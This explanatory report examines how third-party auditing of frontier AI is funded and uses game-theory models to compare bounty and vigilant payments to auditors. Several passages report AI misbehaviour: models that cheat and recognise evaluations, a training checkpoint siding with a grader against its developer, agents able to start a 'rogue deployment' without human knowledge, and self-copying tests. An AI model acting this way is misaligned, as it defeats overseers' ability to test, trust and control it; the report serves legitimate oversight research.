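# Government funding of third-party AI auditing and the cost of developing detection methods

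## What is a third-party AI audit, and who pays for it today?

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation independent of an AI developer examines the developer's systems, practices or safety claims. Interest in such audits centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models before release, but they also have products to sell, and outsiders have few ways of checking what they report. Independent auditors could check these reports, much as accounting firms check companies' financial accounts.

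The field is small. It includes nonprofits such as METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. A few private companies do similar work, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised safety evaluators have only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

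Until recently, developers worked with these organisations purely by choice, but that is starting to change. In Europe, the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act asks developers of models with "systemic risks" to let outside evaluators test those models free of charge, Fortune (2026) reported. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire their own independent auditors to check their compliance every year from 2028, according to a news digest, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some researchers think governments should pay auditors too, because a good audit needs scarce experts, a lot of computing power and test methods that don't exist yet.

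Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they say that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist. More commonly, people use "audit" loosely to include the shorter, shallower outside tests that already exist.

### Governance, empirical and technical audits

A widely used way of sorting audits comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators.

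A governance audit checks whether a company has the right procedures and follows them. The coming Illinois audits are governance audits. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the Illinois law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor then checks each year whether the developer is complying with the law. Much of this work is reading documents and asking staff questions.

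An empirical audit measures what a system does in practice by examining its inputs and outputs. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting which people arrested in the United States would reoffend. ProPublica compared the predictions with what happened over the next two years and reported racial bias. This kind of audit can show that a problem exists but generally can't explain its cause.

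A technical audit examines where and why a system can fail. For the UK regulators, this meant inspecting the system's data, source code and methods. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a paper that uses game theory to study how governments might pay auditors, borrows the regulators' categories but defines technical audits more loosely. Its example is METR's testing of whether Anthropic's Claude and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could carry out a plan to copy themselves. The models completed many of the steps but not the whole plan.

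METR set tasks and observed the results, which the UK regulators might well have classed as an empirical audit. The distinction between empirical and technical audits is blurry for large language models, because an auditor who can't see a model's internals can still learn a lot about where it fails, though less about why. The distinction matters little for funding, because both kinds of audit have to probe the system itself, which requires a test that works.

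### Detection methods and why they wear out

A detection method is any test, tool or procedure that reveals unsafe behaviour by a model or a company. One example is the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI lists among the outside evaluations that supplement its own. Better methods raise an auditor's detection rate, the probability that the auditor catches a company acting unsafely.

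A governance auditor can use much the same checklist for years, but tests of frontier models become outdated faster, partly because the models have begun to detect them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that models increasingly cheat and recognize when they are being evaluated. The auditor then has to work out how such a model would behave when it doesn't detect an evaluation, which repeating last year's test can't show.

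Testing a model through the developer's ordinary interface also reveals the test questions to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on them. In August 2026 AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, tried a way to keep the questions secret. Google placed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models, in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. AVERI sent in encrypted questions from an unused set. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This kept the questions hidden from Google and kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, hidden from AVERI. The protection was imperfect, though. MINT Research notes that some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection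 and that Google's own services helped to verify the enclave.

A third difficulty is that auditors may test a model too late. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the time any tester gets the finished model. It wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Apollo had some evidence that checkpoints differ. It took several from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, fine-tuned them on synthetic documents, and gave them a scenario about breaking a promise. According to MINT Research, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, and an earlier one did so 40% of the time. This result comes from one scenario and a run without safety training, so it doesn't establish that released models hide anything,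 but it does suggest that testing only the final version can miss how a behaviour developed.

All this creates an innovation cost, the cost of inventing or updating detection methods, which is separate from the cost of running another audit with existing methods. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by the auditor Apollo Research, warned that auditors may need to research new methods constantly and suggested that any profits from auditing could fund this research.

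### How deep audits go today

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company might be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
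|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policy | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the model's workings, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
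| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

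Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that audits had reached, and most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

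Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a later, deeper assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covered the AI agents that the companies use internally, which an AAL-1 audit would mostly leave out. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic went further on access, announcing that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company much as employees do.

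These are still exceptions. In September 2026 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* found that most third-party evaluations had given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. Evaluators also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for SecureBio's work on the Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days is less than even the few weeks that AAL-1 assumes, so much of today's practice probably falls below the lowest level of the scale.

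### Where the money comes from

Developers do most of the testing themselves, at their own expense. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and finds that 68% were internal. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds the external evaluations, and some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

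METR is the clearest example of an auditor trying to stay financially independent of AI companies. It takes no funding from them, and its *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. METR is funded mainly by donations from supporters such as The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

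METR accepts free use of AI companies' models in the form of tokens, the units in which developers meter and bill usage. This practice goes back to its early days, when it described its work with companies as informal pilots and received computing credits for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that free usage and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, so refusing their cash doesn't make it fully independent of them.

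AVERI also runs on donations. By its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors included Geoff Ralston, former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and employees of leading AI companies. METR would have had to turn down the employees' donations. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

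Donors sometimes pay to develop new tests rather than to carry out audits. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, invited proposals for new ways of measuring what AI agents can do. UK and US government testers later used some of the resulting tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. Governments can fund new methods similarly. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists grants to third parties as one option, alongside contracts, in-house government work and development by AI companies.

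In other industries, the most familiar arrangement is "auditee pays", in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The British Standards Institution works this way in the wider AI market. In October 2026, it began offering client firms performance tests of their chatbots and assessments of how they manage AI risk, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Firms that evaluate frontier developers can also have other commercial ties to them. Accenture, whose staff now evaluate Anthropic from the inside, has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies.

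Venture capital also funds third-party evaluation, though a narrower range of it. Irregular, a private evaluator that focuses on AI security, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Venture investors expect a return, so they are betting that someone will eventually pay well for the work.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls this funding landscape brittle because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives but don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on what works.

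### The question

In Bova et al.'s case for public payment, every auditor chooses whether to invest in quality. A high-quality auditor pays for the staff, tools and research needed for a substantial detection rate, but "this cost may outweigh any revenue they can extract from AI companies". A low-quality auditor skips this investment and catches little or nothing in the most advanced systems. In their model, the high-quality auditor earns a net profit of −1 and the low-quality auditor earns 0. The profit gap, which is the low-quality auditor's profit minus the high-quality auditor's before any public payment, is therefore 1. They reason that high-quality auditors would already be common if this gap did not exist.

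METR's example doesn't settle whether Bova et al. are right. METR does careful work, but donors cover its costs, so its survival doesn't show whether AI companies would pay enough to keep a careful auditor in business. Bova et al. also concede that their assumption may fail if innovation turns out to be cheap. It remains unclear whether the costs of developing detection methods make careful auditing less profitable than superficial auditing, and whether governments would still need to pay for careful auditing if innovation became cheaper.

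## Why might careful auditing lose money when society needs it?

Bova et al. model auditing as a game between auditors and AI companies. An auditor decides how much to invest in catching unsafe behaviour, and the companies see this decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely. A careful auditor can push the companies into developing their systems safely, which benefits the companies but leaves the auditor worse off.

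### The order of play

In the game, a government requires every AI company to work with an auditor before deploying an advanced system. The auditor moves first and chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. In Bova et al.'s main examples, the detection rate is 0.6 for a high-quality auditor and 0 for a low-quality one. The zero is a simplification, and when Bova et al. gave low-quality auditors some ability to catch unsafe companies, paying for quality still helped, but less.

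A company can then always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when it sees that its auditor is high-quality. The auditor's choice between careful and careless work matters most for companies that take the last option, because it determines whether they are safe.

A company can only do this if it knows which kind of auditor it has. That seems plausible, since the company deals with the auditor's staff and sees what they ask for. But Bova et al. assume that the government can't tell the two kinds apart, and much of their argument depends on this difference in knowledge.

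The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players occasionally try something new and otherwise tend to copy peers who earn more, rather than working out the best move in advance. It has 50 auditors and 50 companies, and its output is how often each pattern of behaviour occurs in the long run. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, and when the model had only about 10, they behaved less predictably and auditing did less to reduce risk.

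### Why companies cut corners

The companies' side of the game comes from an older model of an AI race, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built in *To regulate or not* to study when regulation helps. Two firms compete for a large prize, such as being first to market with a powerful new capability. A firm that skips safety precautions works faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

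In Bova et al.'s main example, a firm that skips precautions is 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of disaster. The figures below give payoffs in prizes per unit of time, where one unit is the time a safe firm needs to finish. They ignore the cost of the safety measures, which is only 0.01 on this scale, and the income from products sold along the way.

If both firms are safe, each has an even chance of winning and gets 0.5 on average. If both are unsafe, they still have even chances and finish 1.5 times as fast, but each has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so each gets 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If only one firm is unsafe, it always finishes first and gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and its safe rival gets 0.

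So a firm does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Against a safe rival it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and against an unsafe rival it gets 0.3 instead of 0. Both firms therefore choose to be unsafe and get 0.3 each, when they could each have had 0.5 by both being safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The safe firm's payoff of 0 rests on the harsh assumption that it loses the race even when its reckless rival has a disaster. If the safe firm instead collected the prize whenever that happened, it would get 0.6 against an unsafe rival, twice what it would get by being unsafe too, and the pressure to cut corners would be much weaker. The assumption fits a race in which the first firm to finish captures the market permanently, or in which a disaster spoils the market for everyone. It fits less well if customers would move to the surviving firm.

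With a high-quality auditor, whose detection rate is 0.6, a lone unsafe firm has a 40% chance of escaping detection and getting its usual 0.6. This contributes 0.24 to its average payoff. The other 60% of the time, the auditor catches the firm, which then has to slow down to half the speed of a safe firm. It can still overtake its rival, with a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one in three, which contributes another 0.2. The total is 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe.

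| A firm's average payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, no detection | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe, no detection | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Safe, detection rate of 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe, detection rate of 0.6 | 0.44 | about 0.25 |

With the auditor in place, acting safely is the better choice whatever the rival does. The detection rate could be somewhat lower, since about 0.42 is enough for these values of risk and speed. A rate of 0.2 or 0.3 would not be enough, so an auditor who invests a little and catches the occasional offender might not change anyone's behaviour.

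Bova et al.'s published payoff table gives a different result because it omits the speed advantage from the lone unsafe firm's payoff. Without detection, that firm would then get 0.4 instead of 0.6 and have no reason to cheat on a safe rival. This looks like a misprint, although it also appears in their 2023 preprint. Han and colleagues include the speed advantage in their original table, and the formula that both papers give for the upper edge of the "dilemma zone" works only if the payoff includes that advantage.

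### The dilemma zone

The dilemma zone is the range of risks in which society would prefer companies to be safe but competition leads them to take risks. Its two edges follow from the payoffs above. Let r be the risk of disaster and s the speed advantage.

The lower edge is the point at which two safe firms start to do better than two unsafe ones. Two safe firms get 1/2 each and two unsafe firms get (1 − r) × s/2 each, so the safe pair does better when r is larger than 1 − 1/s.

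The upper edge is where competition itself starts to favour safety. Han and colleagues find it using risk dominance, a standard test that compares how well each choice does on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a population that learns by copying, the choice that does better is more likely to take over. A safe firm's two possible payoffs, 1/2 and 0, add up to 1/2. An unsafe firm's payoffs, (1 − r) × s and (1 − r) × s/2, add up to (1 − r) × 3s/2. Safety therefore does better when r is larger than 1 − 1/(3s).

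The dilemma zone therefore runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed advantage of 1.5, it covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78, and the example's risk of 0.6 is well inside it. Above 0.78, firms fear disaster enough to act safely without an auditor. Below 0.33, firms take risks and are better off for doing so.

Bova et al. reverse the inequalities in both the condition for society to prefer safety and the condition for competition to favour it. They define p as the chance of avoiding disaster and write that society prefers safety when p is greater than 1/s, but it should be less than 1/s. The preprint has the same errors. They probably don't affect the results, because the graph captions put the two edges in the right order.

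A high-quality auditor shrinks the zone by lowering its upper limit. With a detection rate of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, competition begins to favour safety at a risk of about 0.4 instead of 0.78. Better detection than this isn't always an improvement in the model, because a perfect auditor would make firms behave safely even if the risk were zero, and they would give up speed for no benefit. Bova et al. call this overregulation, and they find that a detection rate of around 0.6 comes closest to making firms behave safely only when society wants them to.

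More competitors make the dilemma worse. Han and colleagues calculate that in a race among five firms, the upper edge rises from 0.78 to 0.94 while the lower edge stays at 0.33. With more firms, it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win, so the others have less reason to hold back. A race among several firms probably describes frontier AI better than a race between two.

All of these figures assume that the prize is close enough to outweigh everyday income. Han and colleagues find that when it is a long way off, firms mostly behave safely of their own accord and can even be more cautious than is best for overall welfare. The case for paying auditors is therefore strongest for people who think a decisive lead in AI can be won soon.

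Han and colleagues also define what society prefers narrowly, as the firms' own average payoff, with no allowance for harm to anyone else. Bova et al., for example, imagine that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50%, mainly from misinformation, and that skipping precautions makes a company four times as fast. The dilemma zone would then run from 0.75 to 0.92. A risk of 0.5 falls below it, so by that measure auditing would mostly slow down companies that society wants to go faster.

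Few people would accept a 50% chance of disaster in exchange for speed. It looks acceptable here only because the disaster harms only the firm that caused it. When Bova et al. add public harm equal to a fifth of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare in many more situations. For the catastrophic risks that auditors such as METR look for, the harm to outsiders could be far larger, and society would want safe behaviour at much lower levels of risk.

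### The auditor's loss

The auditor can predict how the companies will respond. In the main example, they will be safe if it chooses high quality and unsafe if it doesn't. But Bova et al. set the auditor's profit at −1 for high quality and 0 for low quality, so an auditor that maximizes profit chooses low quality. The companies are then unsafe and get 0.3 each instead of 0.5.

In the paper's units, the prize per unit of time is worth 100, so each company would gain 20 if both became safe. Its auditor would lose only 1 by making that happen. These numbers are illustrative, but in the kind of failure Bova et al. have in mind, a small payment to the auditor could produce a large benefit, and nobody in the market has arranged to pay it.

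Bova et al. assume the −1 rather than measure it. They give two reasons for expecting a careful auditor to earn less. First, it has to pay for scarce talent and for enough capital to examine very large models, especially if it wants to find the root causes of a problem. Second, they expect companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably. The companies in the model don't shop around for a lenient auditor, but the −1 already includes the effect of any such preference, along with the auditor's costs.

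High-quality auditors may be rare because few companies have had to hire an auditor, even if careful work would pay well once they did. This possibility weakens the inference Bova et al. draw from that rarity, that careful work pays less. In the model, every company must have an auditor, but in reality developers have until recently dealt with auditors only by choice.

The model also leaves out AI users, who might reward a company for passing a strict audit. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026) have since used the same kind of game theory to study users alongside AI developers and regulators.

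The argument depends only on the profit gap between high-quality and low-quality auditors, so it holds even if both make money. If high-quality auditors earned a profit of 1 and low-quality auditors earned 2, the temptation to skip the investment would be the same. When Bova et al. reduced the gap to zero but kept a public payment that auditors lose if they miss unsafe behaviour, high-quality auditing became the norm. With no gap and no payment, auditors in the model would have no financial reason to prefer high-quality or low-quality auditing.

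The simplest remedy would be for the government to pay every auditor the same amount for each company it audits. If it pays 1.2, a high-quality auditor makes 0.2 and a low-quality auditor makes 1.2. The gap between them is still 1, so low-quality auditing remains more profitable. A larger payment wouldn't help, because it would raise both profits equally. Bova et al. therefore consider payments that depend on what the auditor catches or misses.

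This objection to a flat subsidy is convincing for firms that mainly want to make money, but less so for a nonprofit like METR, whose purpose is to do careful work. A subsidy of 1.2 would turn such an auditor's loss into a small surplus and let it hire more people. Flat funding could therefore keep committed auditors going, but it wouldn't make careless ones careful, and the government would waste money on any of those that applied.

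The government may also have some information about which auditors are serious. Bova et al. accept that if evaluating AI systems is very expensive, the two kinds of auditor are easier to tell apart before they do any audits. A serious auditor would need things that are hard to fake, such as experienced researchers and a lot of computing power, and the government could direct its money to auditors who had them.

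### Why customers may not pay for quality

In most markets, sellers can charge more for a better product. This is harder for auditors, partly because the people who rely on an audit can't easily tell whether it was good. A report of no problems looks the same whether the model is safe or the auditor missed something. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it.

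Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer and haven't solved it. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, note that there is still little agreement on what audit quality means. Auditing frontier AI is harder still because the disasters auditors most want to prevent may never have happened before, so there is no track record to check their work against.

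The audited company may well know how careful its auditor is, as Bova et al. assume, but it gets only part of the benefit of a careful audit. Most of the people a good audit protects are outside the company and pay nothing for it. Ehrmann and Prinz (2023), in *The auditing game*, describe the same problem in accounting. Correct auditing is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, but private firms supply it and the companies they audit pay for it. In theory, an auditor's concern for its reputation should discourage shallow work, but Ehrmann and Prinz point to the many accounting scandals that have happened anyway.

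A new detection method has a public-good problem of its own. Suppose an auditor spends a year developing a better test for deception and then publishes it. Rival auditors can use the test without having paid for the research, so they can charge less for an audit. The auditor could keep the test secret, but then other researchers couldn't check that it works, and only the auditor's own clients would be tested with it. Either way, an auditor has less reason to develop new methods than their value to society would justify. The problem mainly affects the cost of innovation, since rivals who copy a method still have to pay for the staff and computing to run it. It also varies by test, because a list of questions is easy to reuse, while a method that depends on an experienced team may stay with that team for years.

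Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way around the difficulty of judging quality. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover. Each government would decide what results it wanted, check that a regulator's methods could achieve them before licensing it, and keep checking afterwards. A regulator that failed could lose its licence. Because all the private regulators would have to meet the government's standard of quality, they would compete on cost and efficiency.

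Such a scheme would make the low-quality option much less attractive if the government could tell when a regulator was failing. For self-driving cars, it could count accidents. Hadfield and Clark also discuss testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, where the government has nothing comparable to count. They suggest that a group of experts decide whether a testing company's work justified "high confidence" that the model would withstand the best known attacks. To decide that well, the experts would need to know what a good test can find and keep up as models and attacks changed. The government would therefore have to pay for some of the same scarce expertise as the auditors it was licensing.

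## What form of public payment would lead auditors to invest in detection?

A government that can't tell careful auditors from careless ones may still learn some of what auditors catch and miss. Bova et al. compare two forms of payment that use this information. Under a bounty payment, the government pays an auditor only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant payment, the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Bova et al. conclude that bounties would fail but vigilant payments could work.

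Bounties are appealing because the government pays only for results, so it pays nothing if every company is safe. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered a similar choice for law enforcement in 1974. They preferred rewarding success to punishing signs of weak enforcement, as Adamson and Rentschler note in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (2021). Bova et al. reach the opposite conclusion for AI auditors.

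### Why a bounty doesn't pay for careful work

Bova et al. use backward induction, working out the last move in the game and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. The companies move last, and in the main example they act safely only if they see a high-quality auditor.

If the auditor chooses high quality, it deters the companies from being unsafe, so it never collects a bounty and still loses 1. If it chooses low quality, the companies are unsafe, but it catches none of them and earns 0. It therefore chooses low quality.

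A larger bounty doesn't help, because the high-quality auditor never collects it. It could even do harm. Suppose a low-quality auditor catches 20% of unsafe companies and the bounty is 10. The low-quality auditor then earns an average of 2 per company it audits, while a high-quality auditor still loses 1.

The size of the bounty matters more if companies would be unsafe no matter who audited them. A high-quality auditor would catch 60% of them, so any bounty above 1.67 would cover its loss. But auditing would not have deterred these companies, and could only slow down the ones it caught.

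Economists had found much the same problem in ordinary law enforcement. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014) study an inspector who is paid according to the number of offenders caught. The employing authority can't see how closely the inspector monitors people or how many of them offend.

Suppose that everyone offends when there is no monitoring, and that the share of offenders falls steadily to zero as detection becomes certain. With a detection rate of 20%, 80% of people offend and the inspector catches 16% of the population. With a detection rate of 80%, only 20% offend and the inspector again catches 16%. A reward based on detections is the same in both cases, so the inspector chooses the lower rate because it is cheaper. In this example, detections peak at a detection rate of 50%, and no reward based on them, however large, could lead the inspector to go higher.

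Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider inspectors who want to reduce crime for its own sake. A strongly motivated inspector monitors closely without a bounty. A larger bounty leads this inspector to monitor less closely, because weaker monitoring leaves more offenders to catch. A bounty could therefore make careful nonprofit auditors less careful, at least if they needed the money enough to respond to it.

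### When companies can't see the auditor's quality

The case against bounties is strongest if companies can see how good an auditor is before they decide how to behave. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studied a game in which the inspector moves first, as the auditor does here, and found that stronger rewards for enforcing the law led to more violations.

Bounties do better when the two sides have to guess what the other will do. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game of this kind between two AI systems. One answers questions, sometimes badly, and the other decides whether to check the answers. The checker pays a cost for each check and earns a reward for each bad answer it catches. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is:

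(reward for a catch − cost of a check) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If a check costs 1 and false alarms carry no penalty, a reward of 2 leads to good answers 50% of the time, and a reward of 10 raises that to 90%. The share never reaches 100%, because the checker would then have nothing to catch and would stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so systems that learn gradually may not settle there.

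Some of the same researchers as in Bova et al. later found a similar limit in a model of AI regulation. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, let a government reward regulators, who could be private auditors, for catching unsafe developers. A careful regulator's profit minus a careless one's is:

−c + x(1 − y)(b − v)

Here c is the cost of careful regulation, x is the share of users who trust AI, y is the share of developers who follow the rules, b is the reward for catching an offender and v is the cost of punishing one. As y approaches 1, the expected reward falls to zero but c stays the same. Suppose that all users trust AI, careful regulation costs 1 and each catch is worth 5 after the cost of punishment. Careful regulation then pays only if fewer than 80% of developers follow the rules.

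In this model the reward led to some safe development, as long as AI was not too risky for users. Alalawi and colleagues also let users see each regulator's reputation and avoid AI systems overseen by a bad one. Since the regulators' funding depended on people using AI, a careless regulator lost income even when every developer was safe. That also worked, if careful regulation didn't cost too much. It resembles a vigilant payment, except that users, rather than the government, take the money away.

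A government might therefore get some benefit from bounties if it could hide auditors' quality from companies, but that would be hard to do in a long audit.

### False findings and bug bounties

Bounties also give auditors a reason to fake or exaggerate findings. Bova et al. warn that this may happen particularly when companies are trying to be safe and real violations are rare.

Adamson and Rentschler show how rewards for success can lower the quality of evidence. They model a police officer who earns a bonus for each solved case and divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating. Raising the bonus reduces crime up to a point. Beyond that, the officer spends so little on investigation that punishment becomes less accurate and crime rises, even though a larger share of cases is solved. An auditor that depended on bounties might similarly produce many findings with weak evidence.

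Bova et al. also worry that bounties could turn auditors and the many AI safety advocates who work inside AI companies into opponents. The government could accidentally create much the same incentives as a bounty if it gave its highest ratings to the auditors that reported the most violations and those ratings brought in future work.

Software companies already run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws in the companies' products. Bova et al. cite evidence that these programmes consistently find flaws for about the cost of hiring a few more engineers.

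Bug bounties differ from other bounties because the company sets up the programme itself, wants to hear about the flaws, and generally faces no punishment when a researcher finds one. The best researchers also tend to earn the most, whereas Bova et al. assume that careful auditors earn less than careless ones. Bova et al. expect that a bug bounty programme would run into the same trouble as other bounties if a regulator started penalising companies for the flaws it uncovered. Bug bounties are also a poor substitute for audits, since they are good at finding individual vulnerabilities but may miss problems with a system's basic design.

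### How large a vigilant payment has to be

With a vigilant payment, a high-quality auditor no longer needs to catch anyone to be paid. The payment is g, the auditor's profit before payment is r_h for high quality and r_l for low quality, and the low-quality detection rate is p_l. If the auditor chooses high quality, the companies are safe, so it has nothing to miss and keeps the whole payment, for a profit of r_h + g.

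If the auditor chooses low quality, the companies are unsafe, and it keeps the payment only if it catches them anyway. Bova et al. put the chance of this at p_l², so its expected profit is r_l + g × p_l². High quality is the better choice when

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) ÷ (1 − p_l²)

The payment has to be larger than the profit gap divided by the chance that a low-quality auditor loses its payment. In the main example, the profit gap is 1 and a low-quality auditor catches nobody, so it is certain to lose its payment and the threshold is 1. If a low-quality auditor had a detection rate of 0.5, its chance of losing the payment would be 0.75, and the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. At the main example's levels of risk and speed, a detection rate of 0.5 would be enough to make companies safe, so the higher threshold matters only where companies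 are harder to deter.

Bova et al. don't explain in words why they square the detection rate. The most likely reason is that two companies race against each other in the model, and an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both. If it catches each one half of the time, it catches both a quarter of the time. The companies' payoffs also square the detection rate to get the chance that the auditor catches two unsafe rivals. For an auditor with only one client, the unsquared rate would make more sense, and a low-quality detection rate of 0.5 would then raise the threshold to 2.

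The table gives an auditor's profit under each scheme with a payment of 1.2, a high-quality detection rate of 0.6 and a low-quality detection rate of 0.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
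| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

High-quality auditors prevail only when the government uses vigilant payments and companies adapt to the auditor's quality. If companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor can collect the payment without doing the work. If companies are always unsafe, even a high-quality auditor is likely to miss one and lose the payment.

### How the payments performed in the evolutionary model

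Backward induction assumes that everyone reasons ahead perfectly. Bova et al. also tested both payments in their evolutionary model, in which 50 auditors and 50 companies learn from experience, sometimes experimenting but mostly copying peers who earn more.

Bova et al. assume that experiments are so rare that each new behaviour dies out or spreads to its whole group before the next experiment begins. The auditors are therefore almost always all high-quality or all low-quality, and the companies almost always share one of the three behaviours in the table, which makes six possible combinations. Bova et al. use the earnings to calculate the chance of moving from one combination to another, then use these chances to calculate what share of the time each combination would hold in the long run.

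Auditors in Bova et al. presumably learn much faster than the published learning rate of 0.02 implies. At that rate, an auditor would copy a peer who earned 1 more only 50.5% of the time, but Bova et al. say they aimed for a 90% chance of copying someone whose earnings were one standard deviation higher. Their appendix also refers to "values" for the two groups, although the paper lists only one.

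With a bounty of 1.2, auditors didn't invest in high quality, and companies behaved as they would have with no auditing. Raising the bounty wouldn't reduce risk either, according to Bova et al.

With a vigilant payment of 1.2, high-quality auditing became common in much of the dilemma zone. Companies there became safer and welfare improved. Outside the zone, a few auditors still chose high quality, which slightly reduced welfare.

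Even so, some auditors in the dilemma zone stayed low-quality. When all auditors are high-quality, a company that is always safe earns the same as one that is safe only because of its auditor, so companies can drift into always being safe. Auditors then discover that they can stop investing and keep the payment, since there is no unsafe behaviour for them to miss. Once they do, companies that take risks begin to earn more, and unsafe behaviour returns. Vigilant payments work best when auditors believe that companies would take advantage of a careless audit.

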